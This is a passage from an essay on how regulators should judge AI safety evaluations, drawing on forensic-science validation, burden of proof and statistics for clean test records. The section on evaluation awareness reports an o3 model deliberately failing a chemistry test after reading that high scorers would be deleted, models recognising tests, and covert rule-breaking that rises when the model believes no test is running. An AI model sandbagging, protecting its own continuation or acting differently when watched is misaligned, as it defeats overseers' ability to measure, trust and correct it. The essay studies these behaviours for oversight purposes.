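- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from flaws of method that could undermine them. A provider might show this with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, repeated runs under varied conditions, or close reading of transcripts.
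- External validity means that the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A provider might show this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.
- Reproducibility means that the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. A successful repetition by an independent team is one way to show it.

Signatories must also use elicitation that is at least state of the art and matches what a likely attacker could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). They also need independent outside evaluators, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as a comparable one or they can't find an evaluator despite reasonable efforts, according to the institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

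These definitions are sensible, but they don't include a pass mark. The examples are optional, and the Code has no figure for a "large enough" sample. One provider could run a test ten times and another a thousand, and both could claim to have met the standard. The right number depends on the decision, so a single figure for every test would be a mistake. Each test still needs its own figure, though, and for now the provider usually chooses it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) suggests practices for each stage from design to documentation.

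The Code also applies only to the companies that sign it. The Commission could therefore criticise a provider for a test that nobody can reproduce and then rely on a test of its own with the same fault. General EU law offers some protection by requiring the Commission to examine a case carefully and give reasons for its decision. It would be simpler for the Commission to announce that it will hold its own tests to the Code's definitions.

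The AI Office is still working out other requirements. In October it published its current views on *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, and in November it issued a *Call for participants* for a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside a developer.

### What US law requires

American laws concentrate on who should assess a model and how often. Several of them use the term independent verification organisation (IVO), meaning a licensed body of outside experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, reviewed the legislation in November. The main measures are:

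| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | The state can designate organisations as IVOs, but no developer has to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
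| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | IVOs with a federal licence would assess frontier models for catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Large frontier developers would need an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports, which give officials grounds to ask questions but don't establish how good a test has to be. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary. A company that ignored its outside auditor would be breaking a promise that nobody could enforce under the accord.

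Illinois therefore has the firmest requirement for outside scrutiny, but it doesn't apply until 2028. Even then, an annual audit could meet a legal deadline and still give a regulator little evidence about whether to restrict a model. Kalkar and colleagues report that many of the bills acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing AI and fall back on existing guidance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

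The US government has clearer rules for AI that it uses itself. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a 2025 memo from the White House budget office that covers "high-impact" systems. Agencies must test these systems under realistic conditions before using them, and an independent reviewer within the agency must check the risk assessment for gaps. Private buyers have no such protection, and the paper describes a law school that nearly signed a licence forbidding it to "test or review" the AI system it was buying.

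### Whether demanding strong evidence leaves risks unstudied

Policymakers and researchers disagree about how much evidence should come before regulation. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard before policymakers commit to a strong policy.

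Casper and colleagues, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), quote both and reply that the available evidence gives a biased picture of the risks. Developers choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have not happened yet. Many researchers who could study these harms receive money from the companies that regulation would affect. A regulator that waits for strong evidence will therefore tend to overlook risks that nobody has studied, and developers have little reason to study them. Casper and colleagues point out that the tobacco industry used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

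They also cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because if every launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine safe launches in a row would still happen about 39% of the time (0.9^9). But engineers had warned of the danger before the last launch, so the example doesn't quite support acting without evidence. The lesson is that a short record of success shouldn't outweigh a specific warning.

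The case for a high standard is that weak evidence leads to arbitrary decisions. If a regulator can restrict a model because of one alarming transcript, two regulators may reach opposite conclusions from the same transcript, and a developer can't tell how to satisfy either. Courts may also overturn such decisions, and that risk is greatest for the first few. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that wants the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement were likely to "set the tone for years". She was arguing for acting soon, but her point is also a reason to make sure that the first restriction or fine survives a challenge.

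The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what companies may do (such as banning a food ingredient), from process regulation, which makes them document and investigate (such as requiring nutrition labels). They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Bommasani and co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence only for policy that commits governments heavily. Neither position rules out making developers report their tests while demanding much better evidence before banning a model.

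They could still disagree about measures in between. Casper and colleagues consider the harm from process rules practically negligible, which seems right for registering a model or filing a report. The claim is less convincing for an evaluation that gives outsiders a model's weights, since a leak could do serious and permanent damage. Such an evaluation produces evidence, but a regulator should still have a specific reason for it.

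### Whether precaution needs less proof than punishment

An obvious compromise is to require less proof for measures that prevent harm than for measures that punish. Regulators can delay a fine while they gather evidence, but a dangerous model may cause harm during the delay. A fine also condemns the company, while a precaution implies only that the risk is too high to ignore. EU law already does this in part, since the Commission can block a model in an emergency on a prima facie finding.

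This settles much of the dispute, but a precaution can cost a company more than a punishment. Suppose a provider has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion and earns €12 billion a year from one model in the EU. The largest possible fine would be €1.5 billion. Keeping the model off the EU market for two months would cost the provider about €2 billion. It would be strange to require strong proof for the fine and almost none for the larger loss just because only the fine is a punishment.

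It makes sense to require stronger evidence for measures that are more burdensome or last longer. A regulator might restrict a model for 30 days on a prima facie case, but have to show on the balance of probabilities that the danger is real before renewing the restriction. When it imposes the restriction, it should also name the test that would settle whether the danger is real. Otherwise a temporary measure can become permanent without anyone having to produce better evidence.

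Lowering the threshold for evidence doesn't make up for a bad test. Urgency may justify acting on a small sample, but not on a result that a harmless model would be just as likely to produce.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two things. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence leaves the question open. Separating them makes sense in AI regulation because the developer has most of the evidence even when the regulator has to prove the case.

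The burden of production should fall mainly on developers, because they hold the models, logs and earlier test results, and the public can't get these any other way. Casper and colleagues add that without a duty to document dangers, companies have a reason not to write them down. They quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later be used against them in court. If regulators had to prove everything from public information, the developer that examined its own model least carefully would be the safest from regulation.

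The burden of persuasion matters most when a test is inconclusive. If Apollo's audit of OpenAI fails to reach a conclusion because the two sides couldn't agree on access, someone still has to decide what OpenAI may do next. OpenAI can carry on if the regulator has to prove danger, so a developer gains by refusing access. If the developer has to prove safety instead, OpenAI has to wait, which gives it a reason to cooperate. Medicines regulators take the second approach and require companies to show that a new drug is safe and effective before they sell it.

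AI developers can't meet that burden if it means proving that a model could never do harm because, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, no current evaluation can establish the upper limit of what a model can do. They can reasonably meet it for a narrower claim, for example that skilled attackers with eight hours and specified tools rarely get past a model's safeguards. If the test is too weak to support that claim, the developer hasn't met its burden, even if no attacker succeeded.

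To punish a company, the regulator should have to prove that the company broke the law, and the company should get the benefit of the doubt. EU courts already take this approach when the Commission fines companies for breaking competition law, and they would likely treat AI fines the same way. A developer that refuses access may deserve a fine for the refusal, but the refusal doesn't prove that its model is dangerous.

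### What proportionality requires

EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to demands for evaluations. A measure must be suitable (reasonably effective at achieving a legitimate aim), necessary (no less restrictive measure would work as well) and balanced (its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit).

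Suppose a regulator wants to order a six-month uplift study to find out whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. The study is unsuitable, however rigorous it looks, if its harmless stand-in tasks don't depend on the skills that real attackers lack. The legal principle therefore requires validity, because a test that can't answer the regulator's question can't justify any burden. The study is probably unnecessary if one of the less burdensome steps that the Frontier Model Forum describes, such as comparing benchmark scores with an older model's, answers the question. If none of them does, the study may be the least burdensome test that can answer it.

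Whether a study's cost is justified depends on how much depends on its result. Spending several million euros is easy to defend if the study will decide whether millions of people get a model without safeguards, but hard to defend if the developer has already agreed to keep the strictest safeguards whatever the result, because what the regulator learned would not change its decision.

Mougán and colleagues warn that there is no accepted method for judging when an evaluation is proportionate. Regulators therefore rely more on their own values, and risk protecting the public too little or burdening developers too much. They have some discretion if the judgement is complex and a court would be no better placed to make it afterwards. They can make that discretion easier to defend by writing down, before ordering a test, which decision it will inform, which results would change that decision,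 and why a cheaper test would not be enough.

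## Showing that the test measures what it claims

A test result can support a decision only if the test measures what the decision depends on. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular use of a result, so a test can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, a virology quiz may be a good measure of what a model knows about viruses but a poor measure of whether it could help a novice grow one.

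Forensic scientists have dealt with this problem for longer than AI evaluators, but courts had relied on fingerprint examiners for about a century before anyone ran a large study of how often the examiners were wrong.

### How forensic scientists came to test their methods

In the 1990s, DNA analysis gave courts an independent check on older kinds of evidence. By 2016, it had cleared 342 convicted people, according to *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advises the US president. In many of these cases, expert witnesses had wrongly told juries that similar hairs, bullets, bite marks or shoe prints tied the defendant to the crime. In 2002, the FBI used DNA to recheck 80 cases in which its examiners could not tell two hairs apart under a microscope. In nine of them, the hairs came from different people.

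The US National Research Council reviewed forensic science in 2009, on the orders of Congress. It concluded that much forensic evidence reached criminal trials "without any meaningful scientific validation", and that the causes were systemic.

PCAST followed in 2016 with criteria for methods that compare features, such as fingerprints or marks on bullets. It split validity into two parts:

- Foundational validity means that studies have shown a method to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (other examiners get it too) and accurate, at levels good enough for the intended use.
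- Validity as applied means that this examiner used the method reliably in this case, and claims no more for the result than the studies support.

PCAST said that experience, certification and agreement among practitioners can't replace measured error rates. Of the seven methods it reviewed, it found that clear tests had shown only two to be valid, and that nobody had properly tested three. Bite-mark examiners could not even agree on whether an injury was a human bite. One well-designed study put firearms examiners' rate of false matches at 1 in 66, but PCAST wanted a second before accepting the method.

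American courts ask similar questions. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to assess scientific evidence before a jury hears it. Judges consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use and whether its field generally accepts it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence also requires "reliable principles and methods" and a reliable application of them to the facts. PCAST equates the first requirement with foundational validity and the second with validity as applied.

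*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* reports that federal courts had been ignoring some of the rule's requirements and that forensic experts routinely overstated their conclusions. Since December 2023, whoever calls an expert has had to show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, according to the text reproduced by the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

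The questions courts ask under *Daubert* and Rule 702 also apply to AI evaluations, though neither standard establishes when a regulator should act on one. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) applied these questions to three methods of detecting watermarks, the hidden statistical patterns that some AI models leave in their text. No method satisfied more than two of the five *Daubert* factors.

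### How often fingerprint examiners are wrong

The best model for a validation study is one the FBI ran with the research firm Noblis, reported in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011). The researchers recruited 169 working examiners and gave each about 100 of 744 pairs of prints. Each pair contained a print like those found at crime scenes and a cleaner one taken under controlled conditions. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They made the non-matching pairs hard by searching a database of 58 million people for similar prints.

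The examiners wrongly matched prints from different fingers (a false positive) in six of 4,083 comparisons, or about 0.1%, and no two examiners made the same error. They wrongly ruled out a match between prints from the same finger (a false negative) far more often, at a rate of 7.5%. Most examiners (85%) made at least one false negative, although 65% of them said they knew of no such mistake in their careers. Examiners with more years of experience were not significantly more accurate.

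The false-positive rate depends on whether inconclusive answers count as comparisons. PCAST leaves them out, because the evidence against a defendant is normally a conclusive answer, and so gets 1 in 604 from the same study. It justifies this with the extreme case of a method that gives 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tries, which has an error rate of 1% if inconclusive answers are included and 100% if they are left out. A second laboratory's study of fingerprints produced a rate of 1 in 24. Flaws in the studies may explain part of the gap between the two results, but the gap is a good reason not to rely on one study of any method.

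AI evaluators should copy the design but set different priorities. Fingerprint examiners tend to treat a false match as the worse mistake because it can send an innocent person to prison. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the worse mistake is usually a miss, because a developer may then release the model without the safeguards it needs. A miss rate of 7.5% would be hard to accept in such a test.

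### Defining what the test should measure

Psychologists use the word construct for an ability or tendency that they can only infer from a test. "Ability to help with a cyberattack" is a construct, and a test's construct validity is how well its tasks capture the construct. The tasks may leave out part of it, as a virology quiz leaves out manual laboratory work. Success may also depend on something irrelevant, such as whether the model writes its answer in the format the marking program requires.

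An evaluator can look for both problems before the test. She asks experts which skills the construct requires, notes which tasks need each one, and looks for skills no task covers. Then she looks for ways to pass without the skills and ways to fail despite having them. After the test, she should repeat the second check on the transcripts. In Zero Energy, for example, the score didn't measure quite what AISI had intended because of the misconfigured router.

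Many evaluations would do badly on these checks. A 2023 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, cited by Kalkar and colleagues, found that evaluations mostly measured what text models can do and neglected the models' effects on users and society. In a smaller example, Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests in a jailbreak test.

Scorecards that add up points for different qualities are especially risky. Tamim and Khan built one for watermark detectors, with 12 criteria and 60 points. A method called Unigram got 40 points, just enough to be rated "conditionally forensic ready", even though it missed 83% of unaltered watermarked texts and all of them after paraphrasing. The scorecard also gives points for qualities such as documentation and peer review, which don't make a detector accurate. Tamim and Khan present this as a limit of point scoring in general, and a regulator should expect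 the same problem with a safety scorecard unless it sets a minimum for the qualities that matter most.

### Finding faulty questions and faulty marking

A benchmark can have good questions and still score the answers incorrectly. In 2026, auditors found faulty items in FrontierMath and in two benchmarks that test whether models can fix problems in real software, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench grades a model's solution by running software tests on it, and a test that checks for something the task description never mentioned can reject a good solution.

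Suppose a benchmark has 500 problems, and the tests for 50 of them reject every correct solution. A model that solves 440 of the 450 sound problems scores 88%, although it solved 98% of the sound problems. If a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores above 90%, a model that solves every problem correctly will score exactly 90% and won't trigger them. A model that scores above 90% must have given answers that satisfy some of the faulty tests, which suggests that it saw those answers in training.

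High scores are also evidence about a benchmark's answer key. GPT-6 Astra could score 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 only if nearly all the answers in the key are right, or if the model had somehow learned the wrong ones. An auditor with little time should start with the problems that every strong model fails, because faulty items are likely to be among them. The auditor should also sample problems that models pass, because a lax test can accept a wrong solution.

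The marking needs its own validation. PCAST separates objective methods, whose steps a machine or a person could follow with little or no judgement, from subjective ones. An evaluator can validate an objective method step by step, but can validate a subjective one only by measuring how often examiners get the right answer, a point PCAST repeated when it answered its critics. PCAST calls this a black-box study because it treats the examiner's reasoning as something that can't be inspected.

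A program that checks whether a model found a hidden piece of text is objective. A language model that marks open-ended answers is also automated, but nobody has specified how it reaches its verdicts, so an evaluator should treat it as a black box too. She should compare its verdicts with those of experts, as in the water-plant example. The sample should include answers from the model under test and harmless answers that look harmful, as the fingerprint study included lookalikes. She should report how often the marking model was wrong and how often it could not decide.

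Human markers need the same check. The fingerprint examiners who knew of no past mistakes were probably sincere, because in ordinary casework nobody tells them when they wrongly rule out a match. Markers should also work without knowing which model wrote an answer or what result the team expects. FBI scientists found that fingerprint examiners often changed the features they had marked on a crime-scene print after seeing a print that seemed to match it.

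### Checking that the test can find what is there

A null result means little unless the test would have detected the capability in a model that had it. Evaluators can check this with a positive control, a model they know has the capability. If the control fails too, the problem is with the test.

Tamim and Khan made 30 watermarked texts with each of three methods and ran the detectors on them unaltered. The detectors found nine, six and five. Without this check, someone might take "no watermark found" as good evidence that a person wrote a text, even though the detectors missed most of the watermarks. Tamim and Khan also ran the detectors on paraphrased human writing to check for false positives, and one wrongly flagged 5.4% of it. They used small samples and an open-source version of Google's detector, so the rates may not apply to the one Google itself uses.

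AISI had not planted a way into the Zero Energy network, so when GPT-5.6 Sol failed to get through, the range might have been impossible to solve. GPT-6 Astra's success was an unplanned positive control. It showed that the range could be solved, which made the older model's failure much better evidence of a lack of skill, although the harness may still have suited Astra better.

At the frontier there is often no positive control, because no existing model is known to have the capability. Evaluators then have weaker options:

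- They can train a copy of the model on solutions to similar tasks and see whether it passes. This shows that the harness and the marking work, but not that the testers could have drawn out the skill in a model that nobody had trained this way.
- They can have human experts attempt the tasks with the same tools. This shows that the tasks are possible, but people may succeed by means that the harness denies to a model.
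- They can give the model the solution to the first stage and see whether it completes the others. This tests the later stages only.

The next section shows how to calculate the strength of the evidence from a null result, given how often the test finds the capability in a control.

### Checking whether scores predict behaviour in use

Even an accurate test may not predict what happens outside it. Ulery and colleagues warned that their study tested only one stage of fingerprint work. In a real laboratory, a second examiner may check a match. No two examiners in the study made the same false match, so an independent second check would have caught all six false matches. How an AI model behaves in use also depends on the monitors and tools around it. A monitor may catch a harmful answer that counted as a failure in the test, and a model that seemed harmless may become dangerous when connected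 to a tool that the testers didn't include. Kalkar and colleagues want findings to apply only to the version, users and setting that the evaluators examined.

PCAST set the same kind of limit on DNA analysis. It accepted some computer programs for separating mixed DNA from three people, but only if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA, because studies had not established accuracy outside those limits. An AI test is also valid only within a certain range. If testers have validated a set of hacking tasks that take a skilled person an hour, they can't assume that the scores predict success in an attack that takes a week.

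When a failure is fairly common, a developer can check the test's prediction directly. Before release, the developer writes down the rate it expects in ordinary use. After release, it draws a random sample of real conversations, while protecting users' privacy, and scores them by the same rule as the test. If the test predicted 1% and the sample gives 5%, the test needs correcting before anyone relies on it for the next model. Few developers publish such comparisons, and the methods are immature. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a report in which NIST found broad agreement on the need to monitor AI systems after release but few validated ways of doing it.

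This check can't work for catastrophes. Fingerprint researchers could collect thousands of prints from known fingers, but nobody has a collection of AI-assisted biological attacks to compare test scores against. Evaluators can validate the links in the argument separately, for instance by checking that the judge marks correctly and that novices get stuck at the step the test covers, but they can't measure how often the whole argument leads to the wrong conclusion.

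### When a model can tell that it is in a test

Evaluation awareness can change how a model performs on a test. The model may behave better if it thinks it is being tested, or hide an ability that it expects to get it into trouble. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test and found a note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then submitted answers that failed the test. Forensic science offers no direct help with this problem, because evidence such as a fingerprint doesn't change in response to being examined.

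Measurements suggest that models are getting better at recognising tests and less likely to mention it. According to O'Brien, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. Opus 4.6 disclosed its suspicion in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. The 80% figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which the model mistook real use for a test, since a model that always suspected a test would score 100%.

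Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment on this, also with o3. When researchers removed thoughts about being in a test from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is better evidence than a count of remarks in which the model suspects a test, because the researchers changed the thoughts themselves and measured the effect on behaviour.

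Reading a model's written reasoning won't always reveal awareness of being tested. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found signs of such awareness at a rate of 6.5% in the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview model, compared with 0.8% in the written reasoning.

If a model can recognise tests, its results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model breaks rules in 1% of the situations it takes for tests and 10% of those it takes for real. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.8% (0.8 × 1% plus 0.2 × 10%). If the next version recognises 95%, they will measure about 1.5%. The new version will seem nearly twice as safe, although it behaves the same as the old one in situations it takes for real. Running more tests won't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong rate.

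Null results and good behaviour are in doubt if a model may have known it was being tested, because it can pretend to be unable to do something or behave better than usual. A demonstrated capability, such as breaking into a network, remains valid whatever the model believed, because the model can't fake it. Apollo Research wants evaluators to assume that awareness materially affects every test in which they see only a model's inputs and outputs. That is a sensible default for tests of honesty or obedience, but too strong for Zero Energy. Apollo's business is testing models, and it was arguing for deeper access to them, although its o3 figures don't depend on that argument.

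Evaluators with enough access to a model can reduce the problem by suppressing the internal signals linked to awareness of being tested and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tools. The method has its own validity problem, because suppressing these signals may change more than the model's belief that it is being tested.

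A simpler idea, taken from tests of forensic examiners, is to hide test cases in ordinary work. Examiners know when someone is watching, so PCAST recommends slipping test cases into their casework. Ulery and colleagues also thought it ideal to test examiners without their knowledge, but said this might be impossible where the evidence consists of physical objects. An AI developer can do it more easily, by copying a real task from its own staff's work and changing only the detail that matters for the test. If the model treats the copy and the original alike apart from that detail, the evaluator has some reason to think that the model didn't notice it was being tested.

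### How long a validation study stays useful

Validation takes time, and developers release new models before it is finished. After the FBI matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to the wrong man, a review committee recommended a study of examiners' accuracy, and the results came out in 2011. The seven-year delay did not make the results out of date, because human fingers had not changed. AI models change much faster, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra in less than three months.

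A method that works on one model may fail on another. Tamim and Khan cite a study in which the same watermark detector, under the same attack, identified 86% of watermarked texts from one language model and 33% from another. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that evaluators have to reassess a model whenever its developer updates it.

Some of the evidence can be reused when a new model appears, so evaluators don't have to start from nothing each time. If experts have shown that an attacker needs a certain skill, that remains true at least until someone finds another route. A corrected answer key also remains usable as long as the questions stay secret. The judge's error rate, the quality of the elicitation and the model's awareness of the test all depend on the model, so evaluators have to check them every time. A team that prepares these checks beforehand may be able to run them in days. PCAST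 would call the reusable evidence foundational validity and the rest validity as applied, but the division is different in AI testing because a new model can undermine the foundational evidence too.

### Declaring and justifying assumptions

Since no evaluation can validate every link, an evaluator should at least state which ones she is taking on trust. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require this. A developer that relies on evaluations to show that a model is safe would publish its assumptions and its reasons for believing them, unless publication would help attackers. Outside experts would review both the assumptions and the reasons.

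They name three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks a dangerous capability, and find these assumptions much easier to defend when the risk is misuse by people than when it is a model acting on its own.

| Assumption | For misuse by people | For a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The testers have considered every route to harm | Defensible if they can find every route that attackers could, which is hard when the attacker is a state | Much harder to defend, because the model may notice routes that people miss |
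| A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task | Defensible if the testers understand attackers well | No known way to defend it, because the model may not need the skills that people need |
| The testers drew out everything that matters | Defensible if they had more access than attackers will, such as a version without safety training | No known way to defend it, because they must get close to the model's true limit, and it may underperform on purpose |

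The second assumption requires more than a resemblance between the test and the real task. A null result is reassuring only if the test task is necessary for the dangerous one. If there is another way to do harm, a model may fail the test and still be dangerous. The unplanned route through Zero Energy shows that this is a practical worry. A positive result is alarming only if the ability to do the test task is close to sufficient for doing the dangerous one. A multiple-choice quiz on laboratory methods might come close to meeting the first condition but fall well short of the second.

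Developers also use evaluations to predict what their next model will be able to do. They look for a precursor, a lesser skill that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify the assumptions behind this, including that the precursor always comes first and that it comes early enough for testers to notice it.

A declaration need not be long. For a null result on a hacking test, it might include these entries:

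- *The tasks are possible.* Two human experts completed all of them with the same tools.
- *The harness works.* An older model that can do such tasks passed nine out of ten.
- *The model tried.* It behaved the same way in copies of real tasks, but the testers had no access to its internal activity.
- *Attackers have no easier route.* Three specialists agreed, and nobody has tested this.

A regulator reading this can see that the first two entries have good support and the last rests on opinion. If a decision depends on the last one, she knows which test to order next. The format has two weaknesses. A developer can fill it with stock phrases, and nobody can declare an assumption they haven't noticed. Outside review helps with both but can't fully solve the second.

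Barnett and Thiergart go much further than disclosure and want AI development to stop if the developer can't adequately justify its assumptions. By their own account, nobody can yet justify several of them, so this would halt frontier development now, whatever the tests found. Regulators can require the disclosure without the halt, and the case for a halt depends on how likely and how large the danger is, which a list of unproven assumptions doesn't establish.

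### What to do when no validated method exists

Nobody currently knows how to test some claims about AI models, and evaluators have to report this. These include the claim that a model acting on its own could not cause a catastrophe, and the claim that a model that behaves well in tests would behave just as well if it were sure that nobody was watching. Barnett and Thiergart would still run evaluations related to these claims because the results can reveal dangers, but they would not let developers use the results to argue that a model is safe.

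PCAST reasoned similarly about bite marks. Some practitioners feared that courts would fail to convict guilty people without this evidence. PCAST replied that the proper response was to develop a valid method rather than admit an invalid one. It thought bite-mark analysis so unlikely to become valid that it advised against spending much on developing it.

DNA analysis is a more hopeful precedent. Early DNA laboratories had no validated procedure for deciding whether two samples matched, and in 1989 a court in New York refused to admit their evidence. Forensic and other scientists then worked out reliable methods, and the analysis of DNA from a single person became the standard by which people judge other forensic evidence.

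A court that excludes bad evidence decides the case on the rest, and acquits the defendant if the rest isn't enough to convict. A regulator that rejects an unvalidated safety test still has to decide whether to allow the model, and either choice may be wrong. It can ask the developer for a narrower claim that existing methods can test. It can also require safeguards that would work even if the untested claim were false, such as limits on what the model can reach without a person's approval. If neither is possible, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of persuasion, which the regulator should decide before it sees the score.

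## Calculating how much a result proves

Two valid tests can both find nothing wrong with a model but differ greatly in how much they prove. A clean result proves more if a dangerous model would have been less likely to produce it. Evaluators can often estimate that probability before the test, while they can still change its design.

### Likelihood ratios and odds

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose models that have a certain hacking skill pass a test 90% of the time, and models that lack it pass 10% of the time, through luck or faulty marking. A new model fails the test. The probability of that result was 10% if the model has the skill and 90% if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio for having the skill is 1/9.

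To get from this ratio to the probability that the model has the skill, an evaluator also needs the odds before the test. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and 80% means 4 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, then takes a simple form:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

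A regulator who started with odds of 1 to 1 that the model has the skill ends at 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Another, who started at 4 to 1 because the developer's previous model had the skill, ends at 4 to 9, or about 31%. The two can still agree on how strong the test's evidence is. For this reason, forensic experts who use likelihood ratios report only the ratio and leave the prior odds to the judge or jury. AI evaluators can likewise leave the prior odds to the regulator, who has other evidence about the model and is responsible for the decision.

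A test's error rate limits how large the ratio can be. PCAST calculated a false-match rate of 1 in 604 for fingerprint examiners, so a reported match is at most 604 times as probable when the prints came from the same finger as when they didn't. In the water-plant example, the automated judge wrongly flagged 5% of harmless answers, so a single flag has a ratio of at most 20 until an expert checks it.

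Likelihood ratios can also be calculated from counts. If experts confirm two harmful answers in the 200 water-plant conversations, that count is about 140 times as probable at a harm rate of 1% as at 5%.

### What a clean record rules out

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each independent trial, the probability that it gives none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calls this the probability of false certification. At a harm rate of 1%, it is about 37% for 100 trials. Keeping it below 5% takes 299 trials at a harm rate of 1% and 2,995 at 0.1%.

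The same formula gives the highest harm rate that remains plausible after a clean record. This is the rate p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. By this "rule of three", an evaluator can be 95% confident after n clean trials that the harm rate is no higher than 3/n.

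*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained the rule to doctors with the example of a dye that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, for the new dye's rate of serious reactions, so these results can't rule out that it is twelve times as dangerous as the old one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells the example.

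*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated the rule of three for surgeons reporting operations without a death, and limited it to samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, the exact 95% upper limit on the event rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The same reasoning applies to a perfect run of successes. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would match GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy in about one of every 20 sets of 12.

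"95% confident" means that if the harm rate were above the limit, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. It doesn't mean that the harm rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. That probability also depends on what people knew beforehand. Winkler and colleagues suppose that doctors expected the new dye to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that it was at most five times as risky. After a clean record in 167 patients, their 95% limit would be 0.11% instead of 1.8%. A regulator might have similar grounds for optimism about a minor update to a well-studied model, but not about a model with a new kind of capability.

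Using the upper limit in further calculations can also lead to underestimating a risk. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000, and using that limit gave a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder. A best estimate of the false-positive rate, which was lower, gave about 5%, so the cautious figure made her situation look less serious. An AI developer who made the same mistake with a monitor that had never raised a false alarm could respond too slowly to its first real alarm.

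### How many clean trials a decision needs

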